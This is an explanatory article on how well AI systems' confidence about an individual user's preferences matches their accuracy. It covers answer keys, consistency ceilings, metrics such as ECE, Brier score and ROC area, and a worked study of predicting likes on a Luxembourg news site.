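# Calibration of AI confidence about individual users' preferences

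## What it means for an AI system to be sure about one user's preferences

Many AI systems guess what a particular person wants. A film service orders its titles differently for each subscriber, and a chat assistant may suggest a restaurant based on a remark from last month. Such a guess is an inferred preference, which the person has never stated outright and the system works out from past choices, conversation or what similar people like. The guess usually comes with some confidence, which may be given as a probability or only as a phrase such as "you would probably prefer". Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the guesses are right.

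The idea of calibration comes from forecasting and medical statistics. Few experiments have applied it directly to one person's tastes, so some of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as likes on news comments or choices between snacks.

### The guess and the confidence in it

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that pairs chat assistants with simulated users. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to book a flight from New York to Los Angeles for a traveler who wanted American Airlines, one layover and lounge access. The traveler had not yet mentioned any of these preferences when GPT-5.5 recorded a $280 Southwest flight via Houston in its first reply. The benchmark allows only one recorded choice per item, so the assistant could not change it when the traveler objected.

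A cheap flight was not an absurd guess, but it was a mistake to treat it as settled. Across the models in the benchmark's main comparison, 18 of the 50 choices recorded in a first reply were wrong (36%), compared with 2.0% of the 9,821 choices recorded later in the conversation. The benchmark did not ask for confidence, so these figures can illustrate overconfidence but not measure it. Still, an irreversible choice makes sense only when confidence is close to 100%.

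A stripped-down version of the same job shows where the confidence sits. In the task that Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, use, every flight is four numbers: departure time, duration, stops and price. The user puts a hidden weight on each, one of five values from −1 to 1, which leaves at most 625 possible users. A flight's value to the user is the weighted sum of its four numbers. An ideal assistant starts with a probability for each possible user and updates it after every choice it observes:

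P(weights | all choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | weights) × P(weights | earlier choices)

The assistant uses these beliefs to estimate how much the user would like each of three new flights, converts the estimates into probabilities, and recommends the flight with the highest one. The probabilities express how confident the assistant is in that recommendation. Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% lead to the same recommendation as 36%, 32% and 32%, so a correct recommendation is very weak evidence that the assistant's confidence was justified.

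### A score, a set or a hedge

The simplest form of confidence is a numerical score for one guess. Language models produce such scores because they compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before writing one. *Value of Information* (2026) uses a prompt that lists a user's past flight choices, offers three new flights and stops just before the flight number. It then takes the model's raw score for the number it picks as the model's confidence. Judging whether such scores are right requires many guesses. About 80% of the guesses scored at 80% should be correct, so one wrong guess doesn't show that the score was wrong.

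An assistant can also answer with a prediction set, such as "Flight 1 or Flight 3". With a 90% target, nine in ten sets should contain the flight the user takes. The set grows when the assistant is less sure. A set that lists all three flights always contains the right one but is no help, so a useful set must be small as well as reliable. Conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to choose the size of the sets, can guarantee that they meet the target on average.

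A verbal hedge such as "You would probably prefer the morning flight" has no fixed probability, so somebody has to assign one before anyone can check it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its numbers from a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". But individual readings vary widely, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" for anything between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common.

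*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a hedge such as "probably" as a distribution of the probabilities that different readers would take it to mean. On that view, a model uses "probably" correctly if, over many guesses that carry the word, the share that are correct matches the probability readers collectively think it means. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models rank probability words much as people do but attach higher probabilities to them, so readers can infer a lower probability than the model meant.

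### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Suppose three assistants make the same ten guesses about which of three flights a traveler will take, and eight of the guesses are right. The assistants differ only in their confidence.

| Guess | Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 99% | 80% | 100% |
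| 4 | right | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | right | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | right | 99% | 80% | 60% |
| 7 | wrong | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | right | 99% | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | right | 99% | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 80% right | 98% | 80% | 80% |

A system is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p that it uses, a share p of the guesses at that level is right:

P(guess is right | confidence = p) = p

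Assistant A fails this test. Its confidence averages 98%, but only eight of its ten guesses are right, so it is overconfident. Assistant B passes because it gives every guess 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. But it is nearly useless, because the traveler can't tell from its numbers which two bookings to check. Assistant C also passes, since all five of its guesses at 100% are right, as are three of its five at 60%. The traveler can accept the first five bookings and check only the others.

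Assistant B lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right guesses from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right guess has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. B scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because all its guesses have the same confidence. C scores 0.81. A scores 1.0 because its right guesses are all at 99% and its wrong ones all at 95%. This makes A easier to fix than B. Someone who knew A's record could relabel its 95% guesses as low confidence, but relabelling B's identical numbers wouldn't help separate its right guesses from its wrong ones.

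In real systems too, a predictor can be better calibrated but worse at telling what a person will like from what they will dislike. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, predicted whether readers of a Luxembourg news site would like or dislike a comment, which is only a rough sign of a preference. One predictor ignored the comment and used the reader's past share of likes as the probability of another like. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average, but it barely separated liked comments from disliked ones (0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Ministral 3 3B, a small language model, separated them somewhat better (0.61), but its confidence was off by more than 16 points on average.

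The contrast is larger on factual questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods of extracting confidence from language models. One method has an average gap of 5 points and discrimination of 0.61, while another has an average gap of 58 points and discrimination of 0.86.

Miscalibration can lead to bad decisions when people act on the predictions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of heart disease risk with almost identical discrimination, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the first model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second 206. Similarly, an assistant that makes a booking whenever its confidence passes some threshold would book too often if it were overconfident about what the user wants.

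Work on personalization also uses "calibrated" in two senses that don't concern confidence. "Calibrated recommendations" match the mix of a user's past tastes, so someone who watched 70 romances and 30 action films gets a list in about that proportion. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) survey them in *Calibrated Recommendations*. "Calibrated" digital twins are language models that stand in for real survey respondents, with the content of their answers corrected towards human answers, as Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SYN-DIGITS*.

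### Two sources of doubt about a person

Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a traveler wants an aisle seat at 50%. It may have no record of this traveler, or it may have a record of forty past flights, twenty in the aisle and twenty at the window. The estimate is the same in both cases, but for different reasons. In *Vision*, a paper that sets out an agenda for home assistants and reports no experiment, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an assistant should distinguish between the two. The first case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little evidence. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the person's own choices.

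More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Consider someone who takes the aisle on 70% of flights, for reasons the assistant cannot observe. An estimate of that 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points after ten flights and less than 5 after a hundred. But confidence that they will take the aisle on the next flight settles at 70% however long the history, so an assistant that reports 95% is overconfident. Asking the user another question is therefore worthwhile when the uncertainty is epistemic, but mostly a nuisance when it comes from variation the assistant cannot observe.

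People's choices vary a good deal, even when the options stay the same. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews experiments in which the same person faces the same options more than once. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's own experiments, participants chose between the same lotteries several times in a row and knew that the question was repeating. Yet 71% changed their answer, almost always on questions where neither option was clearly better, and 29% were willing to pay for a coin toss to decide for them. Choosing a flight is different from choosing a lottery, but people seem likely to waver in the same way between two flights with different drawbacks. In that case, even a good system may be right to have only about 50% confidence in which flight a user will choose.

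It is hard to tell how much of this variation is unpredictable. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people first named a price for each of 60 snacks and then chose between pairs. They chose the snack they had priced higher in only 64% of trials, so a system that knew every stated price and predicted choices from those prices would have been right no more often than that. But people were more likely to repeat a choice when the same pair came back soon, and for all but four participants, the values implied by their other choices predicted a decision better than their stated prices did. The best-fitting model raised the value of a snack by about 18 cents each time a person chose it and lowered the value of the rejected snack by the same amount. A system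 with a record of recent choices could therefore predict some of the variation that had looked random.

An assistant can also be right to stay unsure, or become less sure, as it gets more evidence. In the flight task of Tsvilodub and colleagues, the ideal assistant mostly recovers if one of the user's five choices is random, but stays unsure if three are. Preferences can also change. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests eight language models on conversations in which an invented user's preference holds, then becomes doubtful, then is replaced by a new one. The models acted mainly on the old preference in 83% of replies while it held, 59% once it was doubtful and 52% after the user had revised it. Human judges preferred a reply of that kind in 8.5% of the doubtful cases and 6.2% of the revised ones. The study scored the models'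 behavior, not their stated probabilities, but a model that was overconfident about an outdated preference would behave this way.

### Calibrated for whom

Suppose a travel assistant assigns 80% confidence to every guess about its users' preferences. Its guesses are right 95% of the time for the half of its users who fly on business and 65% of the time for the half who travel with children. The assistant is calibrated on average because 80% of its guesses are right overall, but its confidence is too low for the business travelers and too high for those with children.

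Calibration within groups is stricter, because predictions made with 80% confidence must be right 80% of the time for business travelers and for families separately. When the groups can overlap, this is usually called multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical method that finds miscalibrated groups and corrects them, and that runs on hundreds of Meta's production models. The method can only find groups that the recorded features describe, so the average still hides users whose tastes differ from the majority's in ways that no recorded feature tracks.

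The strictest level would require the confidence to be correct for this traveler in this particular situation. Van Calster and colleagues call its medical counterpart utopic. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves that, for forecasts of numerical quantities, no finite amount of data can verify this level for a forecaster that always gives the same forecast for the same input. In the flight case, each exact situation comes up once and yields one choice, which is compatible with a true probability of 80%, 50% or 10%. The paper's method avoids this limit by adding chance to the forecast itself, but the guarantee is weaker because the stated frequency then comes partly from the random forecast rather than entirely from the traveler's behaviour.

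A compromise is to pool all the guesses about one traveler and treat that person as a group of one. This is possible in principle, but the records are short. In the Luxembourg data, which leave out the most active fifth of users and anyone with fewer than four reactions, the median reader had rated 13 comments. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve of 200 cases in which the event happened and 200 in which it did not. So when an assistant reports 80% confidence about one traveler, almost all the evidence that this figure is reliable comes from other travelers.

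## Deciding what counts as a correct guess about a user

Checking whether an assistant guessed a user's preference correctly requires knowing what the user really wants, which no file records. An auditor has to use a stand-in: what the person chose when asked, how they rated something, what they clicked, what they said when asked again, or whether they accepted what the assistant did. All of these contain errors, which change the measured accuracy but not the assistant's confidence. Marking good guesses as wrong makes the assistant look more overconfident than it is, while marking bad guesses as correct hides real overconfidence.

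### Five imperfect answer keys

The most direct method is to ask the person to choose. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used survey questions that show a product and a price, such as 30 pouches of Capri Sun juice for $9.43, and ask whether the respondent would buy it. People who say yes in a survey may not buy the product, and respondents also make mistakes. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) lists inattention, misunderstanding and lack of effort as reasons a reported choice can differ from the intended one. Random mistakes pull measured accuracy towards chance. Suppose 5% of the recorded answers to a yes-or-no question are mistakes, and an assistant guesses the intended answer correctly 90% of the time. Its score will be 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), so a well-calibrated confidence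 of 90% will look four points too high.

Ratings show how much somebody likes a thing, which a single choice does not, but the two can disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1971 finding that people may choose A over B and still give B the higher number. Noise could explain some of this. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) assembles 323 experiments on choices and valuations and treats both as noisy readings of one underlying preference. Its basic assumption is only that a person's choices and valuations each favor the same option more than half the time. Somebody who favors the morning flight in 90% of choices and 60% of ratings meets that condition, but one choice and one rating from this person will disagree 42% of the time if the two are independent. An AI that is 90% confident this person prefers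 the morning flight would be correct for the choices but 30 points too confident for the ratings.

A rating scale also needs a cutoff between "wants" and "doesn't want", and people don't all put it in the same place. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who listened to responses used narrower decision thresholds than people who read them.

Clicks and likes are plentiful and easy to collect. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a news app, where a click shows that someone opened an article but not that they read it. An article's position on the screen also affects clicks, so a system that puts its best guess at the top makes a click on that guess more likely. Missing clicks are just as hard to interpret. When the app had logged a recommendation list for the day, the list contained the clicked article only about 11% of the time, and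 many readers arrived through headlines, search or other routes. Some recommended articles probably went unclicked because nobody saw them, so an audit that counts those as dislikes understates accuracy.

Clicks can also make a wrong guess look correct. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news posts but engaged with low-quality ones. The study excluded people without this gap, so it doesn't show how common the gap is. But in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of 715 US users' feeds, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also call engagement at best an indirect proxy for what people say they value. A model that is perfectly calibrated about clicks can therefore be overconfident if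 someone reads its 80% chance of a click as an 80% chance that the user wants the post.

Asking people the same question again later helps show whether their first answer was a settled preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were more consistent when their first preference had been strong (74%) than when it had been slight (59%). The study then tested its preference predictor only on strong preferences, where it reached 72.8% accuracy. This restriction makes the correct answers more reliable, but it leaves out the close calls that an assistant faces every day, so an assistant whose confidence matched this accuracy would probably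 be overconfident in use.

Asking someone the same question twice can't distinguish wavering from a real change of mind. A model's score also depends on when the answers treated as correct were collected. In the product survey, one model's predictions matched 57.3% of people's answers in one wave and 55.8% of the same people's answers in the next.

User approval of the finished action is a very lenient test of an assistant that books and buys things. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some even praised the rejected response. If users overlooked an assistant's mistakes at the same rate, an assistant that was right 70% of the time would get 97% approval (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.91).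 That is an extreme case, since few travelers would overlook a flight to the wrong city. But even attentive users may never see the booking they would have liked better, so approval tends to overstate accuracy and hide overconfidence.

### The ceiling set by inconsistency

Even a perfect record of choices leaves a limit, because people don't always choose the same thing. Suppose a traveler picks their favored of two flights 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers agree if both are the favorite or both are the other flight:

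0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%

A system that knew the traveler's favorite for certain would be right 90% of the time. A calibrated system therefore can't be more than 90% confident unless it can tell in advance which occasions will be exceptions.

The ceiling on accuracy (90%) is higher than the rate at which the traveler agrees with themselves (82%), because a retest compares two wavering answers and a prediction faces only one. In practice an auditor sees the agreement rate and has to work back. If the person wavers equally on every two-option question, the formula is:

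best accuracy = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

In the product survey, people gave the same answer in both waves 85.0% of the time, which could mean a best possible accuracy of 92%. But people would also agree with themselves 85% of the time if they had firm answers to 70% of the questions and answered the other 30% at random, with even odds. The best possible accuracy would then be only 85%. These cases can't be told apart without more repetitions, so the ceiling is between 85% and 92%. The study uses 85% as its reference ceiling and reports that its best system, which is about 62% accurate, reaches 73–74% of that ceiling. The same system reaches about 68% of a 92% ceiling. By the same reasoning, the ceiling for the ten people who judged chatbot answers twice is between 68% and 80%.

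These figures assume that the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A real change in taste between the two dates has the opposite effect. Researchers who study recommender systems call this kind of limit the "magic barrier", and *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) estimates it from people who rate the same items several times. Below that barrier, a lower prediction error no longer means a better recommender.

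Some audits remove the inconsistency by collecting several answers and keeping only the most common one. But the traveler's most common answer is always the favorite, so a system that claims 100% confidence looks perfect and one that accurately claims 90% looks underconfident. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) makes the same point about groups of annotators, noting that a predictor that reports the exact split of their answers counts as miscalibrated against the majority label.

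*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an answer key can be when it records only the majority answer. In its artificial example, the true answers for one of three groups of cases split 70 to 30. A standard correction fitted to the majority-only key cut the measured calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error measured against the real spread of answers rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The study concerns disagreement between people, but the arithmetic is the same for one person whose answers vary. Keeping every answer avoids the problem, and in the study's experiments one randomly drawn answer per case worked about as well as the full distribution.

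### How much of a person's answer a model can predict

A ceiling shows how much there is to predict, but not how much of that a model predicts using information about the person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured this in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using four public datasets in which language models had predicted individuals' answers. Twin-2K-500 is a survey of 2,058 Americans with more than 500 questions. The Megastudy covers later studies with people from the same pool, SocSci210 covers 210 social science experiments, and ANES is an American election survey. The answers are mostly survey responses, such as support for a policy, so they are evidence about attitudes and judgments more than about choices of products or flights.

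For each question, the study subtracts the average human answer from each participant's answer. If average support for a policy is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 and one participant answers 80, that person's deviation is +20. A model has to predict these deviations to show that it can tell people apart.

The next step is to separate the stable part of a deviation from the noise. Twin-2K-500 asked the same people the same 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. Only stable differences show up in both answers, so the correlation between the two sets of deviations gives the stable share of their variance. That share was 61.2%, which leaves 38.8% as noise. If the noise is unrelated to the predictions, no predictor can explain more than 61.2% of the variance.

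The stable part has two components. The first, which the study calls the person signal, is some people's tendency to give higher answers to almost everything. The rest, the person-by-item signal, is a person's reaction to a particular question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The study gave GPT-4.1-mini a persona built from each person's other answers.

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the person's earlier answers | Recovered by the model |
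|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | n/a | n/a |

Overall, the model's predictions explained 5.28% of the variance in deviations, about 9% of the ceiling, so most of what it missed was predictable in principle. Earlier answers to the same questions explained far more, but less than 100% because they also contain noise.

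Better personas helped, but not much. In the Megastudy, the explained share was 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with the person's demographics and 4.44% with the whole record. It's not clear whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. A simple regression on the same Twin-2K-500 records explained 15.35%, which suggests that the model didn't use all the information, but the regression was also trained on other people's answers to the target question. Results also varied by subject. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the model recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variance, compared with 0.4% on the 29 questions outside the policy task.

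An ordinary accuracy score shows none of this. On the accuracy measure used for Twin-2K-500, the model scored 72.65 out of 100 and people's own retest scored 81.63, so the model appears to reach 89% of human consistency. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored 75.56, or 92.6% of the retest score. The average beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by reconstructing 12 behavioral studies. The models could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from them.

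The study did not ask the models for their confidence, but their predictions showed something close to overconfidence. If predictions have a correlation of r with people's deviations, calibrated predictions should vary only r times as much as the real answers. In Twin-2K-500, r was about 0.23 (the square root of 5.28%), but on a typical question the model's predictions varied 0.58 times as much as the human answers, about two and a half times what their accuracy justified. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning (further training) made this worse by widening the spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance.

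An audit of personal predictions therefore needs a baseline that uses only the item average, or the most common answer when the question is a choice. If 70% of travelers take the aisle, a system that predicts "aisle, 70%" for everyone is calibrated without using any information about individual travelers. A second baseline should use only the user's own base rate, as with the news readers whose past share of likes served as the prediction. If a user likes nine comments in ten, always predicting a like is 90% accurate, regardless of what the comments say. A system that can't beat both baselines has not shown that it can tell what this user wants from this set of options.

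Another check is to shuffle predictions among users. Ahn and colleagues paired each Megastudy participant with the predictions made for someone else in the same study. The explained share fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% in 10,000 reshuffles, so the small signal came from the individual personas. If a system's accuracy hardly drops after such a swap, most of that accuracy did not depend on the individual user.

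### True of the user or supported by the evidence

A guess can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose a user mentions that she teaches yoga, and the assistant records that she wants vegetarian restaurants. If she does, every answer key above will count the guess as correct. But nothing she said supports it, and the same reasoning will fail for a yoga teacher who prefers steakhouses. A well-supported guess can also be false, as when a user who once said "always book me an aisle seat" has since come to prefer the window.

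Testing for support requires a second label that doesn't depend on whether the guess is true. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, label claims using only the facts a user has revealed, even when the user's full profile agrees with the claim. In the *SimInter* (2026) protocol, annotators use an interview with the user to rate claims on two scales. The first covers whether the interview supports, partly supports, fails to support or contradicts the claim. The second covers whether the claim rests on something specific in the interview, could apply to many users, or is a stereotype.

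Unsupported claims about a user are often based on something in the conversation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had annotators judge user attributes that a language model had extracted from conversations, then used GPT-5.4 to classify the 1,225 uncertain ones. In 54% of these, the extraction model had inferred a lasting trait from narrow evidence, such as "is learning French" from one translation request. In another 16%, it had attributed details of the task to the user, such as five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. Some of these users may well be learning French or working in marketing, so an audit that checked only whether the claims were true would count some unsupported guesses as correct.

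A group average can still be evidence for a guess about a user if the confidence stays modest. If 60% of yoga teachers want vegetarian restaurants, 60% confidence that a particular teacher wants one is justified, but recording the preference as a fact is not. An auditor who labels each guess for both correctness and support from evidence about that user can check whether confidence drops when the support is missing. If it doesn't, the system's good record depends on its users being typical of their groups.

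Support is also a noisy standard for judging whether a guess is correct. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agreement among the three main annotators was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for patients who can no longer say what they want, support may be the only standard available.

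## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Once an auditor has chosen an answer key, measuring calibration requires knowing the confidence of each guess and whether it was right. The main example in this section is a study by Schwager and colleagues of likes and dislikes on RTL.lu, the Luxembourg news site. The language models in the study used between 3 and 72 of a reader's earlier reactions, and the data include thousands of outcomes from real people and a probability for every prediction.

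### Hold out people as well as questions

The test has to use cases the system did not see in training. Recommender studies often train on all but the last of each user's choices and test on the last one. As *HORIZON* (2026) points out, this method doesn't test performance on new users, because everyone in the test also supplied training data. *HORIZON* instead sets aside all the data from some users for testing and adds a cutoff date, so that the training and test data come from different periods.

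A model can be less accurate for users who were not in its training data. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort articles into 15 news categories with the help of six items from the user's history, a task only loosely related to predicting preferences. The model was right 78.4% of the time for users who had appeared in training and 73.8% for users who had not. The study did not measure confidence, but a system that reported 78% confidence in every answer would look calibrated for the familiar users and be more than four points too confident for the new ones.

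*Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) describes a split that avoids this by dividing users into groups that don't overlap and holding back part of each test user's history. The RTL.lu study used a similar split, training on 57,185 cases from 3,247 readers and testing on 13,759 cases from 783 others. For each test case, the model received the reader's real earlier reactions and predicted the next one. The study did not split the data by date or comment, so a comment in the test could also have appeared in training with another reader's reaction.

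### From pairs to a diagram

The models answered "1" for a like and "0" for a dislike. The study rescaled the token probabilities of these two answers to add up to 100% and used them as the model's confidence. If a model gave "1" a probability of 48% and "0" a probability of 12%, its confidence in a like would be 80%. The auditor would then record "80%, right" if the reader liked the comment and "80%, wrong" if not.

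A reliability diagram sorts these pairs into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's lie below it. The RTL.lu study used ten bins of equal width. With two possible answers, confidence in the likelier one can't fall below 50%, so in practice only the upper five bins are used.

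A point on a reliability diagram may represent ten guesses or ten thousand. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) warn in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram doesn't show how many, so it needs a histogram of confidence next to it. The number of bins can also change how the diagram looks. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams.

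An alternative method chooses the bins from the data, assuming that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. It sorts the guesses by confidence and merges neighboring groups whenever the more confident group is less accurate. It also draws a band around the diagonal by simulating outcomes for a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct. A curve that stays inside the band isn't evidence of miscalibration.

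### Four scores and their blind spots

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number. For each bin k, it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence and weights it by the bin's share of the guesses:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − average confidence_k|

Expected calibration error (ECE) has no sign, so the same value can mean overconfidence or underconfidence. Gaps within a bin can also cancel out. If half the guesses in a bin have 72% confidence and are right 78% of the time, while the other half have 78% confidence and are right 72% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its gap is zero.

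More seriously, uninformative confidence can get a better ECE than informative confidence. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) considers a system that is right half the time. If the system always reports 50%, its ECE is zero. If it reports 75% whenever it is right and 25% whenever it is wrong, its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE is 0.25.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one:

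Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose a traveler will take the morning flight with a probability of 70%. An assistant that reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one that reports 90% has an expected score of 0.25 (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²), which is worse because lower scores are better. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that expected calibration error (ECE) is not strictly proper.

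The Brier score mixes several things together, but it can be taken apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) starts with the guesses that share one confidence level p_k. If a share q_k of them is right, their average score is:

q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the error that would remain if the system reported q_k, the true accuracy at that level. Averaging over all levels, with w_k as the share of guesses at each and ȳ as the overall share that is right, gives:

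Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The Brier score can be split into three parts: reliability, resolution and outcome variance. Despite its name, reliability is an error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between confidence levels, and it lowers the score. Outcome variance is the score a system would get by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. The split is exact only if all guesses in a group have the same confidence, so it is approximate when probabilities are binned.

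Log loss uses logarithms instead of squares:

Log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Log loss is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong guess at 99% is about three times the penalty at 80%, compared with one and a half times under the Brier score. A wrong guess at 100% makes the average log loss infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar flare forecasts, one of which had an infinite log loss for this reason, even though its Brier score of 0.184 was better than the 0.193 of a rival whose log loss was finite.

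The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination. It shows, for every possible threshold, the share of right guesses above the threshold against the share of wrong guesses above it. The area under the curve is the discrimination score already used for the three imaginary flight assistants:

ROC area = P(right guess has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

The area depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving every value leaves it unchanged. Studies also differ in which pairs they compare. *CALIBER* (2026) compares right answers with wrong ones, the comparison needed to decide which bookings to check. The RTL.lu study compares liked comments with disliked ones, using the predicted probability of a like.

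Those three assistants, each right on eight of ten guesses, show how much the scores can differ. Assistant A reported 99% or 95% confidence in each guess, B always reported 80%, and C reported 100% or 60%.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (one bin per confidence level) | 0.198 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.181 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.160 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Outcome variance | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
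| Brier score | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Log loss | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| ROC area | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

A has the worst Brier score but the best ROC area. Its whole Brier score comes from reliability, so relabelling 99% as 100% and 95% as 0% would reduce it to zero. One wrong guess at 100% confidence would make C's log loss infinite.

### The Luxembourg readers

All rows of the table below except the first are the study's results. The first row shows what a system would score if it gave every comment a 61% chance of a like, the share of likes in the study's data, assuming the test readers have the same share. Ministral 3 is a family of open language models, and 3B and 8B are versions with about 3 and 8 billion parameters.

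| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | ROC area | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 61% like | 0.610 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.500 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Reader's past share of likes | 0.590 | 0.064 | 0.248 | 0.549 | 0.658 | 0.635 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.491 | 0.165 | 0.281 | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.648 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.294 | 0.587 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
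| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 0.009 | 0.188 | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.643 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.825 | 0.783 | 0.662 |

The constant prediction is perfectly calibrated because 61% of the comments get a like. Its Brier score is the outcome variance, 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. It gives the same answer for every reader and comment, so it has no resolution and an ROC area of 0.5. It still beats both off-the-shelf models on accuracy, ECE and Brier score.

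The constant also beats the study's simple baseline, the reader's own past share of likes. That share contains information about the individual, but the noise in short records apparently outweighs it. Some shares rest on only three reactions, and a reader who liked all three gets a 100% prediction for the fourth. The constant would keep its lead on the Brier score as long as likes made up at least 57% of the test cases.

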